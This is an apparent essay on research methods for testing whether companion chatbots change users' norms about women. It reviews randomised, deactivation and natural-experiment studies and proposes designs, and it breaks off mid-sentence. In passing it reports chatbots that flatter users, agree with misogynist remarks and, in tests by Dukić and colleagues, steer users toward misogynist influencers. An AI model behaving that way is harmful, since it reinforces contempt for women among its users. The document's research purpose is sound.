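A randomised trial can still produce findings that are only correlations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, none of which concerned moral norms.

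The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to talk for longer had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, and their average use ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could still have led someone both to use it more and to feel lonelier. Fang has warned against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier on average.

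The first version of the paper, from March 2025, had a subtler problem because it adjusted for daily minutes of use, which the assigned chatbot itself affected. After this adjustment, it reported that people who typed fared slightly worse than people who spoke. People typed for 4.4 minutes a day on average and spoke to the expressive voice for 6.2. Someone who used the chatbot for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most of the typing group but about average for the expressive-voice group. If keen users tend to be lonelier, comparing people with equal minutes will make typing look harmful even when it has no effect.

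Researchers could bias their results by adjusting for hours of use, or for the number of sexist replies each person received, because the assigned condition can affect both. To learn what heavier use does, they have to assign the amount of use, perhaps by asking half the participants to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and the other half for forty.

### Who leaves before the end

Randomisation makes the groups alike only at the start. Suppose a chatbot that expresses contempt for women changes nobody's mind, but the 10% of its users who most disapprove of such contempt drop out. If nobody leaves the comparison group and scores follow a bell curve, the remaining chatbot users will on average be about 0.2 standard deviations more tolerant of contempt than the comparison group, a difference as large as the effect on social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

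In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91 per cent of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation reached the final session, and dropout did not differ noticeably between versions of the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano lost 28 of their 183 participants, 12 from the Replika group and 16 from the word games group. They analysed only the people who finished, as their preregistered plan specified. Although the two groups lost similar numbers, different sorts of people may have left each one.

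In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7 per cent of people with a chatbot dropped out, compared with 10 per cent of those without. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first group had to complete 12 conversations and the second only two surveys. The researchers report no significant difference in dropout, but their statistics fit a test of three groups, which suggests they compared only the three chatbots with one another. Their comparisons between chatbots are therefore more reliable than any comparison with the group without a chatbot.

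How a trial pays people affects whether they stay in it. Chandra and colleagues paid people for each part of the study whether or not they finished, because they thought it unfair to withhold money. About a quarter dropped out. Guingrich and Graziano paid weekly bonuses for regular use. Bonuses keep people in the trial, but they could also keep someone talking to a chatbot that upsets them, which would be a serious problem in a study of degrading content.

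### Two to four hours with a stranger

Participants in all these trials use chatbots much less than enthusiasts do. Twenty weekday conversations of five to ten minutes add up to between 100 and 200 minutes, and three weeks of Replika at ten minutes a day adds up to three and a half hours. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening would exceed either total within four days.

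Most participants were also newcomers who took part for the money. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 71.5 per cent had never used a companion chatbot. Someone who has designed and named a character and confided in it for a year might be far more open to its opinions, or might already have been influenced by them as much as they ever will be.

Participants also knew that others might read what they wrote. Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded people that staff could see every conversation. Guingrich and Graziano asked for permission to collect the chats only at the end, so that people would talk more naturally, but had told participants to avoid sensitive disclosures. Few men are likely to act out an assault or rant about women under those conditions. The trials therefore probably contain very little of the material that worries campaigners, and their null results provide almost no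 evidence about its effects.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomised trial designed to last longer and examine attitudes to women more directly. The researchers follow people over several months to see how using AI changes what they think and expect of others. They want to know whether a chatbot that seems female affects beliefs about women in particular, and whether any change makes people more or less inclined to help or harm others. The project runs until the end of December 2026, and the institute has posted no results.

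This trial comes closer than the others to the question of contempt for women. The "expectations" it measures might include perceived norms, although its published aims do not mention judgements of right and wrong. But it focuses on the chatbot's apparent gender and eagerness to please, so a null result would not rule out an effect from a chatbot that agrees with insults.

### Trials that an ethics board could approve

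The obvious experiment would assign some people to months of misogynist conversation with a chatbot and others to none, but it would be hard to justify ethically. Ethics boards have allowed experiments with misogynous media, including those that Nater and colleagues pooled, but the exposure is usually brief. A long trial would test for lasting change, which researchers might not be able to reverse by explaining the study afterwards. Stronger evidence that such content does lasting harm would make it even harder to justify assigning anyone to it.

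Kirk and colleagues went through two ethics reviews, put a button for reporting harm in every conversation and gave participants educational material each week, even though they were only studying friendliness. These precautions are sensible, but they may weaken the effect researchers are trying to measure. For example, a man who reads about healthy relationships each week is probably less likely to pick up contempt for women from a chatbot.

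Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by assigning people to less of the content instead of more. They could work with a willing platform to recruit adults who already seek out role-play about, for example, controlling or coercing a girlfriend. Half would keep their current chatbot. The other half would get a version that pushes back, perhaps by having the girlfriend object and leave, or by stepping out of the story to call the conduct abuse. Nobody would get more degrading content than they had already chosen. The researchers could also use a steering vector to test several strengths of pushback.

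The researchers would need the chat logs to check that the pushback occurred. Dropout would probably be the main threat to the trial, because users who dislike the pushback may move to a rival app. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The researchers should keep surveying people who switch apps and count them in their original group, because driving users elsewhere is one of the effects of pushback.

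An ethics board might still object that the researchers would be watching half the users continue something the researchers suspect is harmful. They could partly address this objection by randomly choosing who gets the pushback first and giving it to everyone else after three months. They should also decide beforehand which results would make them stop the trial early.

If the platform won't impose pushback on anyone, researchers can randomise an offer of it. Say 40 per cent of users who receive a prompt switch the pushback on, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. If the group that received the prompt ends up 0.03 standard deviations less tolerant of coercion on average, the effect on the people whom the prompt persuaded is:

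0.03 / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.1

This approach assumes that the prompt affects users only by leading them to switch the setting on. A prompt that mentions abuse could affect users by itself, so its wording should be bland. The approach also needs very many users, because most behave the same way with or without the prompt.

Norm leakage is much easier to study ethically. Researchers could assign some people to a chatbot that obeys curt commands and others to one that acts only on polite requests, then compare the messages the two groups send to a real person some weeks later.

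A trial that compares ordinary role-play with a version in which the chatbot pushes back can't show whether the ordinary version had done any harm. To find that out, researchers would need some regular users to go without role-play.

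## Trials that pay regular users to stop

In a deactivation trial, researchers recruit regular users, pay a randomly chosen group to stop for a few weeks, and let the others continue. For example, they could recruit men who often use a chatbot to role-play controlling a girlfriend, and pay half of them to stop for a month. They would then test whether the men who stopped come to judge controlling behavior in real relationships more harshly than the men who continued. The participants may have used chatbots for years, unlike most people in trials that assign chatbot use.

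### Facebook, mood and attitudes

Much of what researchers know about this design comes from studies of Facebook. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) studied Americans who left the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They became happier and less politically polarised than those who stayed, but knew less about the news.

Two much larger trials followed before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*). The researchers offered about a quarter of these people $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Asking everyone to stop for at least a week made the two groups' experiences more alike, which reduces demand effects and uneven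 dropout.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* that mood improved slightly, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Attitudes hardly changed, and the margins of error ruled out effects larger than 0.04 in either direction on polarisation over political issues and belief in the legitimacy of the election. The 2018 trial had found that polarisation over issues fell by 0.10.

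A French trial with 2,246 people had a similar result. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) found that well-being rose slightly (d = 0.05) among people asked to leave Facebook, while political and social polarisation showed no overall change.

Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, had people in Bosnia and Herzegovina stop using Facebook for the week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, those who stopped thought less well of other ethnic groups afterward than did those who kept using it. The effect appeared mainly among people in ethnically uniform areas, who may have had little contact with other groups except on Facebook. A later trial in Cyprus did not reproduce the main effect, according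 to FORRT, which keeps a record of replications.

Even if the Bosnian result was a fluke, it illustrates a difficulty with deactivation trials, which measure the combined effect of losing one activity and gaining whatever replaces it. In the 2020 trials, people who left Facebook replaced about a quarter of the time they would have spent on its app with time on other apps. A man who gives up his companion chatbot might spend the evening with friends who challenge his views of women, or on a forum that encourages those views. Researchers therefore need to record what people do instead.

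The Facebook trials suggest that a few weeks away can change mood more reliably than attitudes. Facebook may never have had much influence on these attitudes, or its influence may take longer to wear off. Allcott and colleagues allow for both, writing that any effect on polarisation is either small or builds up over more than five weeks.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the design to chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants could still have used a rival app on a phone without being detected, unless they reported it in a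 survey.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People in the 14-day group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Unlike the Facebook trials, this one found no significant effect on mood.

#### A change of plan

Zhao and colleagues preregistered an analysis comparing the groups' loneliness at the end of the two weeks, adjusted for loneliness at the start. For their main analysis, they instead used all five surveys to compare the groups' average change over the whole period, and they also adjusted for demographic differences. Using more surveys usually makes an estimate more precise, but changing the analysis also gives researchers another chance to find a significant result.

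The team disclosed the change and checked its effect by comparing the groups at the end of the trial, as planned, while giving more weight to the kinds of people who had tended to drop out. The estimates were similar in size and direction. This is more reassuring about the size of the effect than about its statistical significance, because the main result's p-value was 0.028, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05, and an analysis that relies on fewer surveys usually has a wider margin of error.

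Dropout could also have inflated the result. Twenty-six per cent of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group, probably because the bonus was less than $6 for one day and $80 for two weeks. If the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, their departure would make the long break look more helpful than it was. But dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect at the final survey. For that, the extra people who left would have to have differed from those who stayed by about 0.7 standard deviations in how their loneliness changed, which is a large difference.

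### Being asked to stop and stopping

Some people who agree to give up a chatbot use it anyway. They may be lonelier or more attached to the chatbot than the rest, so leaving them out could make the two groups no longer comparable. Researchers therefore usually keep everyone in their assigned group, whatever they did. The resulting difference between the groups is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of asking people to stop. The 0.10 fall in loneliness is an effect of this kind.

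To estimate the effect of actually stopping, researchers divide by the share of people who complied. In the 14-day group, 214 of the 263 people who completed the final survey had stayed off AI throughout, or 81 per cent:

effect on those who complied = 0.10 / 0.81 ≈ 0.12

The reasoning is that if the other 19 per cent gained nothing, the whole average improvement must have come from the 81 per cent. This depends on several assumptions:

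- **Being in the 14-day group affected loneliness only by keeping people off AI.** This would be false if the $80 bonus paid for evenings out with friends.
- **Nobody in the one-day group would have stayed off for two weeks anyway.** Among people who use ChatGPT every day, this is probably close to true.
- **People who lapsed gained nothing.** This is doubtful, because a single message counted as a violation. Someone who lapsed once, on the last day, had probably gained about as much as everyone else. If everyone who lapsed gained the full benefit, the effect of stopping would be 0.10, not 0.12.
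- **The people who dropped out complied as often as those who stayed.** If all of them had gone back to AI, only 214 of the original 306 complied, or 70 per cent, and the estimate rises to 0.14.

The corrections are small here, but they can be large when compliance is poor. In the French trial, only about 38 per cent of those asked simply to leave Facebook said midway through that they had not checked their feed at all. Dividing the effect on well-being by that share would raise it from 0.05 to 0.13, which would be misleading because many of the others had cut down and presumably received part of the benefit. Allcott and colleagues handled this better in the 2020 trials by counting the share of days each person used the platform, so one lapse made little difference.

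A campaigner who wants to know what chatbots do to users will care more about the effect of stopping than the effect of being asked to stop. The reverse is true for a health service considering recommending breaks, since some patients will ignore the advice.

Zhao and colleagues did not ask about moral judgements or perceived norms. Their participants also differed greatly from the users campaigners worry about. About 84 per cent used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in the conversations the team collected. The trial is useful for research on norms mainly because it shows that most people who are willing to give up a chatbot for two weeks for payment will do so, and that researchers can check whether they have.

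### Why stopping may not undo a norm

Loneliness can change within two weeks because it depends partly on whom a person has seen lately. Moral norms may change more slowly. A man who has come to believe that most men read their girlfriends' messages won't stop believing it just because he deletes the app. He would need a reason to change his mind, such as a friend's disapproval.

A trial on the social platform X shows that a feed algorithm's influence on users' views can last after the algorithm is switched off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American users, for about seven weeks in 2023, to either a feed of posts chosen by an algorithm or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their views on policy and current events by 0.12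 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching users who already had the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not move their views back.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Something similar could happen with chatbots. In tests by Dukić and colleagues, some replies steered the supposed user towards misogynist influencers. A real user who followed those influencers would still hear from them after giving up the chatbot.

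The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison on X. Participants had chosen their feeds before the trial, so the people who switched the algorithm on may have differed in personality from those who switched it off. For example, they may have been easier to influence.

Less exposure doesn't always change beliefs either. Before Brazil's 2022 election, researchers reduced people's exposure to possible sources of misinformation on WhatsApp. *Deactivation Experiment*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that participants remembered fewer false rumours but that their beliefs did not become significantly more accurate.

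Even an influence that does fade could escape a short trial. Suppose long-term use has made people 0.2 standard deviations more tolerant of snooping on a partner, and half of that shift wears off in every eight weeks without the chatbot. After a two-week break, the difference between people who stopped and people who continued would be:

0.2 × (1 − 0.5^(2/8)) ≈ 0.03

A two-week trial with 625 people would almost certainly miss the difference, so a null result would be compatible with a real effect of past use. After 12 weeks the difference would be about 0.13, but far fewer people would stay away that long. A clear difference would be much more informative, because it would suggest that continued use had been keeping people's tolerance up. Researchers would first have to rule out demand effects and the influence of whatever replaced the chatbot.

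### Telling a passing influence from a lasting one

A lasting influence and no influence at all can look the same when regular users stop. To tell them apart, researchers also need to see what happens when people start:

| Influence of the chatbot | New users, while they use it | The same new users, months after stopping | Regular users who take a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | No change | No change |
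| Passing | Norms shift | Norms return to the control group's level | Norms move back during the break |
| Lasting | Norms shift | The shift remains | Little or no change |

The new users and the regular users may be different kinds of people, as on X. A single trial could avoid this problem by randomising twice. Researchers would randomly assign newcomers to use a chatbot or go without for three months, then randomly choose half of the users to stop, and keep surveying everyone for another six months. Assigning people misogynist content would raise the same ethical objections as in other trials, so the design is better suited to studying norm leakage, for example with a chatbot that obeys curt commands.

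Researchers could vary how long regular users stop using chatbots. Most of the effect of stopping should appear within the first days or weeks if the chatbots' influence is short-lived, but should be larger after 12 weeks than after two if that influence fades slowly.

If a chatbot's influence lasts only as long as people use it, the influence should return when they go back. This is hard to test because people who have taken a break often don't fully go back. After the 2020 trials, people who had left Facebook for six weeks still spent 23 per cent less time on it than the control group. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the 14-day group was less lonely than the one-day group by 0.16 standard deviations. The 14-day group also reported using AI less, although the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The benefit may have lasted after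 normal use resumed, or it may have continued because the group was still using AI less.

### The people who won't stop

Deactivation trials can study only people who agree to stop. Of the 673,388 people who clicked on the invitation to the 2020 Facebook trial, about 8 per cent consented and were willing to deactivate their accounts. Zhao and colleagues likewise accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week.

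Refusal could be a bigger problem with companion chatbots. The questionnaire in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asks users whether they might become "restless or troubled" if they were prohibited from using their companion. People who strongly agree are unlikely to give it up for $40 a week, and it may also have influenced them most. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account longer, though not among those who spent more time using it each day. If established users respond most, a trial that loses them will underestimate the average effect.

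Researchers could randomly vary the payment, offering some people $40 a week and others $200. A larger effect in the group offered $200 would suggest that stopping affects reluctant users more. An ethics board might worry that large payments pressure people who need the money, or that an isolated person could suffer badly without the companion. Researchers could instead ask people to give up only the role-play at issue and keep the chatbot for everything else. More people would probably agree to that, but it would be harder to enforce because researchers would have to read or automatically classify the conversations.

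Researchers should also survey the people who refuse, to see whether their moral judgements and perceived norms already differ from those of the people who accept. The survey wouldn't show how stopping would have affected those who refused. A company shutting down a chatbot or removing a feature could provide evidence of that, because even users who would have refused any payment have to go without.

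## Learning from sudden changes in access

The removal of a chatbot feature is a natural experiment, in which an event outside users' control changes what some of them are exposed to but not what others are. Researchers don't assign people to groups, so they avoid most of the ethical problems of a trial, but without random assignment the two groups may already differ.

### Two groups, before and after

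Researchers usually analyse such events with a method called difference-in-differences. Imagine that app A removes role-play about controlling a girlfriend while app B keeps it. Surveys ask users of both apps how acceptable it is to read a partner's messages, from 0 (never) to 100 (always):

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App A (role-play removed) | 46 | 43 | −3 |
| App B (no change) | 41 | 40 | −1 |

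effect = (43 − 46) − (40 − 41) = −3 − (−1) = −2

App B's users became one point less tolerant even though nothing was removed from their app, perhaps because the whole culture was changing. The method subtracts that point from App A's three-point drop and attributes the remaining two points to the removal. App A's users were more tolerant from the start, but this doesn't bias the result, because the method compares changes in tolerance rather than levels.

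The method assumes that app A's users would have moved in parallel with app B's if neither app had changed. Researchers can't observe this, so they check whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier surveys. If app A's users were already dropping three points between surveys while app B's dropped one, the removal probably did nothing.

### Cable television and wife-beating

The best-known study of this kind on attitudes to violence is Jensen and Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009), which used an annual survey of women in about 2,700 Indian households from 2001 to 2003. In that time, cable television reached 21 of the 180 sampled villages. Its popular soap operas showed city women who had jobs and controlled money. The survey asked whether a husband may beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she cooks badly or neglects the children. After cable arrived, the number of situations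 in which women accepted a beating fell by 0.16 on average, relative to the other villages.

Local entrepreneurs bought satellite dishes and sold connections, more often in richer and more densely populated villages, so cable did not arrive at random. But changes in women's attitudes between the first two surveys did not predict which villages would get cable before the third survey, which gives the parallel-trends assumption some support.

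Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of Jensen and Oster's results but found that the result on beating depended heavily on which situations were counted. Jensen and Oster had described one of the six situations as a wife's family failing to give expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that item, the fall shrank to 0.11 and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. The share of women who rejected beating in every situation did not change. Among women with no schooling, who made up 54 per cent of the sample, cable had almost no effect.

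Both sets of figures could be right. Cable may have led some women to accept fewer excuses for a beating without increasing the number who rejected it outright. Researchers who study chatbots will face the same choice between counting the excuses people accept and counting the people who accept none. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also calculate that 21 villages are too few to detect modest effects reliably, so even the significant results may be flukes. Nobody can check this against the interviews because the raw data are no longer available.

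The speed of the change is another reason for caution. A 2007 version of *The Power of TV* reports that the average village had got cable only six or seven months before the interviewers returned. Jensen and Oster concede that women may just have learned which answer the interviewer wanted to hear, and suggest that even this might be progress. Their perception of the norm would have changed, whether or not their personal judgement had.

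### Soap operas and small families

A study of Brazil used records of conduct instead. The Globo network's signal spread across the country from the mid-1960s, and its evening soap operas portrayed very small families. In 115 serials, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared areas that received the signal at different times and found lower fertility where Globo had arrived.

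In the 2008 version of their study, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, or 6 per cent of the average. Over 35 childbearing years, that comes to about a fifth of a child per woman (0.006 × 35 = 0.21). Brazil's fertility rate fell by nearly three children per woman between 1970 and 1991, so Globo could account for only a small part of the decline.

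Governments had handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that Globo expanded into areas where fertility was already falling. La Ferrara and colleagues found that, after controlling for fixed differences between areas, Globo's coverage was unrelated to earlier changes in fertility.

They also looked for signs that the soap operas had an effect, and not just television. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name children after that year's characters. According to figures quoted in Urban Demographics' *Media Exposure and Reproductive Behavior* (2013), the twenty most popular names for newborns included a main character's name in about 33 per cent of areas with the signal and 8.5 per cent of those without. A rival network, which imported its programmes from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on fertility. That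 fits the idea that the soap operas mattered, but a significant result for one network and a non-significant result for the other don't prove that their effects differed.

The census recorded births but not opinions. The women may have come to think that small families were right or common, or may only have learned that they were possible.

### Violent films and quieter evenings

Crime records are also hard to interpret because watching something takes time that people would have spent on something else. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) compared days rather than places. Between 1995 and 2004, the weekend audience for strongly violent films in American cinemas ranged from almost nobody to 12 million people, depending on what the studios had released. For every million people who watched a violent film, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent that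 evening and by about 2 per cent between midnight and 6 a.m. Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

Young men commit a large share of violent crime and also like violent films. While they are in a cinema they have little chance to assault anyone, and they leave having drunk less than they would have in a bar. Assaults involving alcohol or drugs fell more than other assaults.

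Dahl and DellaVigna calculate, under further assumptions about who goes to which films, that a violent film causes more violence than a non-violent one, as laboratory experiments suggest, but less than the evening out it replaces. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015) point out more generally, in *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media*, that researchers have to account for the activities a medium replaces as well as its direct effects.

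Companion chatbots could have a similar effect. If they keep some aggressive young men at home, assaults might fall even as those men grow more contemptuous of women, so crime figures cannot replace questions about norms. The film study found no effect in the three weeks after a film, but its design could not test for effects over years.

### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

The parallel-trends assumption came under close public scrutiny in a dispute over whether a television programme had reduced teenage births in the United States. MTV began to broadcast *16 and Pregnant*, a reality programme about pregnant teenagers, in 2009. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine argued in 2015 that it had reduced teenage births. MTV was available across the country, so they could not compare places with and without the programme. Instead, they compared television markets where many people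 already watched MTV with markets where few did, and found that births fell further in the high-viewership markets after the programme began. Kearney and Levine (2016) put the overall reduction at 4.3 per cent.

David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner reproduced all these results but challenged the assumption behind them. In about the two years before the programme, births to black teenagers had been falling more slowly in markets with high MTV ratings than elsewhere, and births to Hispanic teenagers had been falling faster. The critics suspected that the recession had affected these groups differently. When they allowed each market its own straight-line trend, the effect among white teenagers was no longer significant. They also ran placebo tests, treating the programme as if it had started in an earlier year, and some of these also showed an apparent reduction in births.

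Kearney and Levine (2018), in *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, reply that trends among white teenagers had been parallel, and that white teenagers account for much of the overall effect. They also object that a separate trend for each market leaves too little variation to estimate anything. This objection matters for research on norms because, if a chatbot changes its users gradually, a model that gives each group its own trend will attribute part of the real effect to that trend.

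Kearney and Levine's answer on the placebo tests is weaker. They ran their own test, with a pretend start in early 2008, and found no significant effect. But the placebo estimate was −1.3, with a margin of error of about 3.3 in either direction, so the test could not rule out a false effect as large as the −3.6 they estimated for the real start date.

Kearney and Levine also cite an earlier table by their critics, which allowed each market a curved trend. The real start date gives an estimate of −1.59 in that table, and they point out that no pretend programme gives a significant reduction in any period that begins in 2000 or later. But three of the table's 18 pretend programmes gave estimates further from zero than the real one, two negative and one positive. The periods overlap, so these are fewer than 18 separate tests. Even so, a method that can produce estimates this large when nothing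 happened provides weak evidence that the programme had any effect.

The two sides also disagree about the mechanism. Kearney and Levine cite tweets by viewers who said the programme made them want to use birth control. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner included the periods without new episodes and found that the programme's link to such tweets and related searches was either insignificant or negative. The programme may still have reduced births, but the evidence does not establish this.

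The teams in this dispute had birth records from years before the programme, which they could use to check earlier trends. Chatbot researchers won't be able to do this if they begin their surveys in the week of an update.

### Changes to companion apps

Several changes to chatbots could serve as natural experiments:

| Event | Who is affected | Possible comparison | Data on attitudes | What could spoil it |
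|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role-play, February 2023 | Users who had engaged in it | Replika users who had not; users of other companion apps | Old Reddit posts | Grief and anger; the feature soon returns for some |
| GPT-5 replaces a warmer model in ChatGPT, August 2025 | People who used ChatGPT for company | Similar users of other assistants | Reddit posts; any panel survey already running | Advance notice; users who go back to an older model |
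| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | Users aged 16 and 17 | Users aged 18 and 19 | Youth surveys, if they ask about both chatbots and norms | Rival apps; false ages |
| State laws take effect, such as New York's in November 2025 and California's in January 2026 | Users in those states | Users in states with no such law | National surveys that record the state | Publicity; companies that change the product everywhere |

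Researchers have used the changes to Replika and ChatGPT to study attachment, but not norms. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treated the removal of erotic role-play as a natural experiment. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas's team later added the arrival of GPT-5 and analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT one. There was no unaffected group for comparison, but it is hard to think of anything except the updates that could have caused such large, sudden jumps.

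The same posts could show whether men wrote about women differently after the role-play ended, but many of the writers were distraught. 404 Media reports that moderators of the Replika forum posted crisis hotline numbers. A man who has just lost what he regards as a girlfriend may write bitterly about women for a month, regardless of how the role-play affected his views. People who are upset also post more, so the posts after the update come partly from different people. Researchers should therefore follow the same writers over time and wait several months after the update before measuring any change.

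Many users who lose access to a chatbot feature will eventually find a substitute. Replika's parent company launched Blush, a separate app for romantic role-play, and Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023) reported that Replika partly reversed its removal of erotic role-play within weeks. The company offered the old version to people who had joined before 1 February 2023. Researchers could compare people who joined just before that date with people who joined just after, although the later group had little or no experience of the feature to lose.

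If users switch to another chatbot when they lose access to one, the comparison measures the effect of losing that app, not of going without chatbots. Trials that pay people to take a break similarly measure the effect of asking them to stop. A null result would be as ambiguous here as in those trials.

The GPT-5 update is a better test of whether constant agreement makes people surer that they are in the right, because the new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. If agreement has this effect, heavy ChatGPT users should have become a little less sure after August 2025, compared with similar users of other assistants. But the update also changed ChatGPT's abilities and style, so researchers could not attribute a difference to sycophancy alone.

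The age limit at Character.AI allows a closer comparison, since 17- and 18-year-olds who use the same app are otherwise much alike. One difference is that many 18-year-olds leave home, which could also change their views about relationships. Researchers could check for this by comparing 17- and 18-year-olds who never used the app.

#### When the news is also a treatment

People also learn from a ban or a new law what others disapprove of. Suppose legislators restrict companion chatbots after hearings about abuse, and news outlets cover the hearings for weeks. Users in that state may come to believe that most people condemn violent role-play. The publicity would then have changed their perceived norms, even if the chatbots had never affected those norms.

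Non-users in the same state see the same news, so researchers can subtract the change among them too:

effect = (users' change − non-users' change, in states with the law) − (the same difference in states without it)

This works only if the publicity affects users and non-users equally, but users have more reason to pay attention. Another risk is that a company will respond to one government by changing its product everywhere, leaving researchers unable to compare places with and without the change. This happened with Replika. After the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children, the update also removed the feature for adults outside Italy.

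National surveys also include too few companion chatbot users. If 5 per cent of a state's adults use companion chatbots and a law reduces those users' tolerance of coercion by 0.1 standard deviations, the state's average falls by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 standard deviations. No survey could detect a change that small, so researchers need to know which respondents use the chatbots.

#### When users choose the date

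Difference-in-differences does not require an outside event. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), the study of Replika users on Reddit led by Aalto University, applied it to people who had chosen to use a chatbot. The researchers grouped people by how likely they were to start using one, judging by their earlier posts, then compared the changes within each group. A breakup that led someone to download the app could still bias the comparison. An outside event largely avoids that problem because users don't choose its date.

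### Who holds the records

Companies have most of the data a natural experiment requires. Their logs record who had engaged in the role-play and how often, when the update reached each person, and who left afterwards. Researchers without these logs have to ask users to recall what they did before a change that many of them resent.

Researchers could also use logs to settle disputes about whether the chatbot or the user usually began sexual role-play, which outsiders can't tell from screenshots. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Reuters that the company emphasised sexual role-play once it realised that this brought in subscriptions (*What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, 2023). Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, disputed that it had lured users with promises of sex.

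Researchers who want more than public posts and donated logs can work with a company, as the MIT team did with OpenAI. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most companion apps are too small to be covered.

Working with a company can limit researchers' independence. Meta cooperated with outside academics on the 2020 trials of Facebook and Instagram. Michael Wagner, a communication scholar appointed by the project to observe, judged the research sound but described its independence as "by permission", because the academics depended on Meta for the data and for knowledge of what the data contained. Outside researchers also have difficulty catching a company's honest mistakes. In 2021 Facebook acknowledged that a data set it had given to researchers left out about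 half of its American users.

The dispute over *16 and Pregnant* shows why critics need access to the data. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner could find the weak points in Kearney and Levine's study because they could rerun it. Kearney and Levine could not run placebo tests on the years before 2005 because they didn't have the restricted birth records. Readers have to take a finding of no harm largely on trust if the only copy of the evidence belongs to a company with a stake in the answer, and the same is true of a finding of harm based on logs that only one campaign group has seen.

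Companies could remove much of this difficulty at little cost. Before a planned update, a company could give the new version to a randomly chosen half of its adult users while the rest kept the old one for three months. An outside team, free by contract to publish whatever it found, would survey both groups before and after this period and share the anonymised results so other researchers could check them. Because chance would decide who got the update first, researchers would not need to assume parallel trends.

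## Why norms may have to be studied in whole communities

A company that gave an update to a random half of its users could still misjudge the update's effect if users influence one another. Perceived norms are beliefs about other people, so they can spread even to those who never open the app. Suppose a boy's chatbot agrees with his sneers about girls, and he repeats them at lunch. His friends, who have never used the chatbot, may conclude that boys their age talk like that.

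### When the control group changes too

Imagine a trial that randomises the pupils of a single school, giving half of them a chatbot. It makes its users 0.2 standard deviations more tolerant of snooping on a partner, and the other pupils pick up 40 per cent of that shift from them. The researchers would find:

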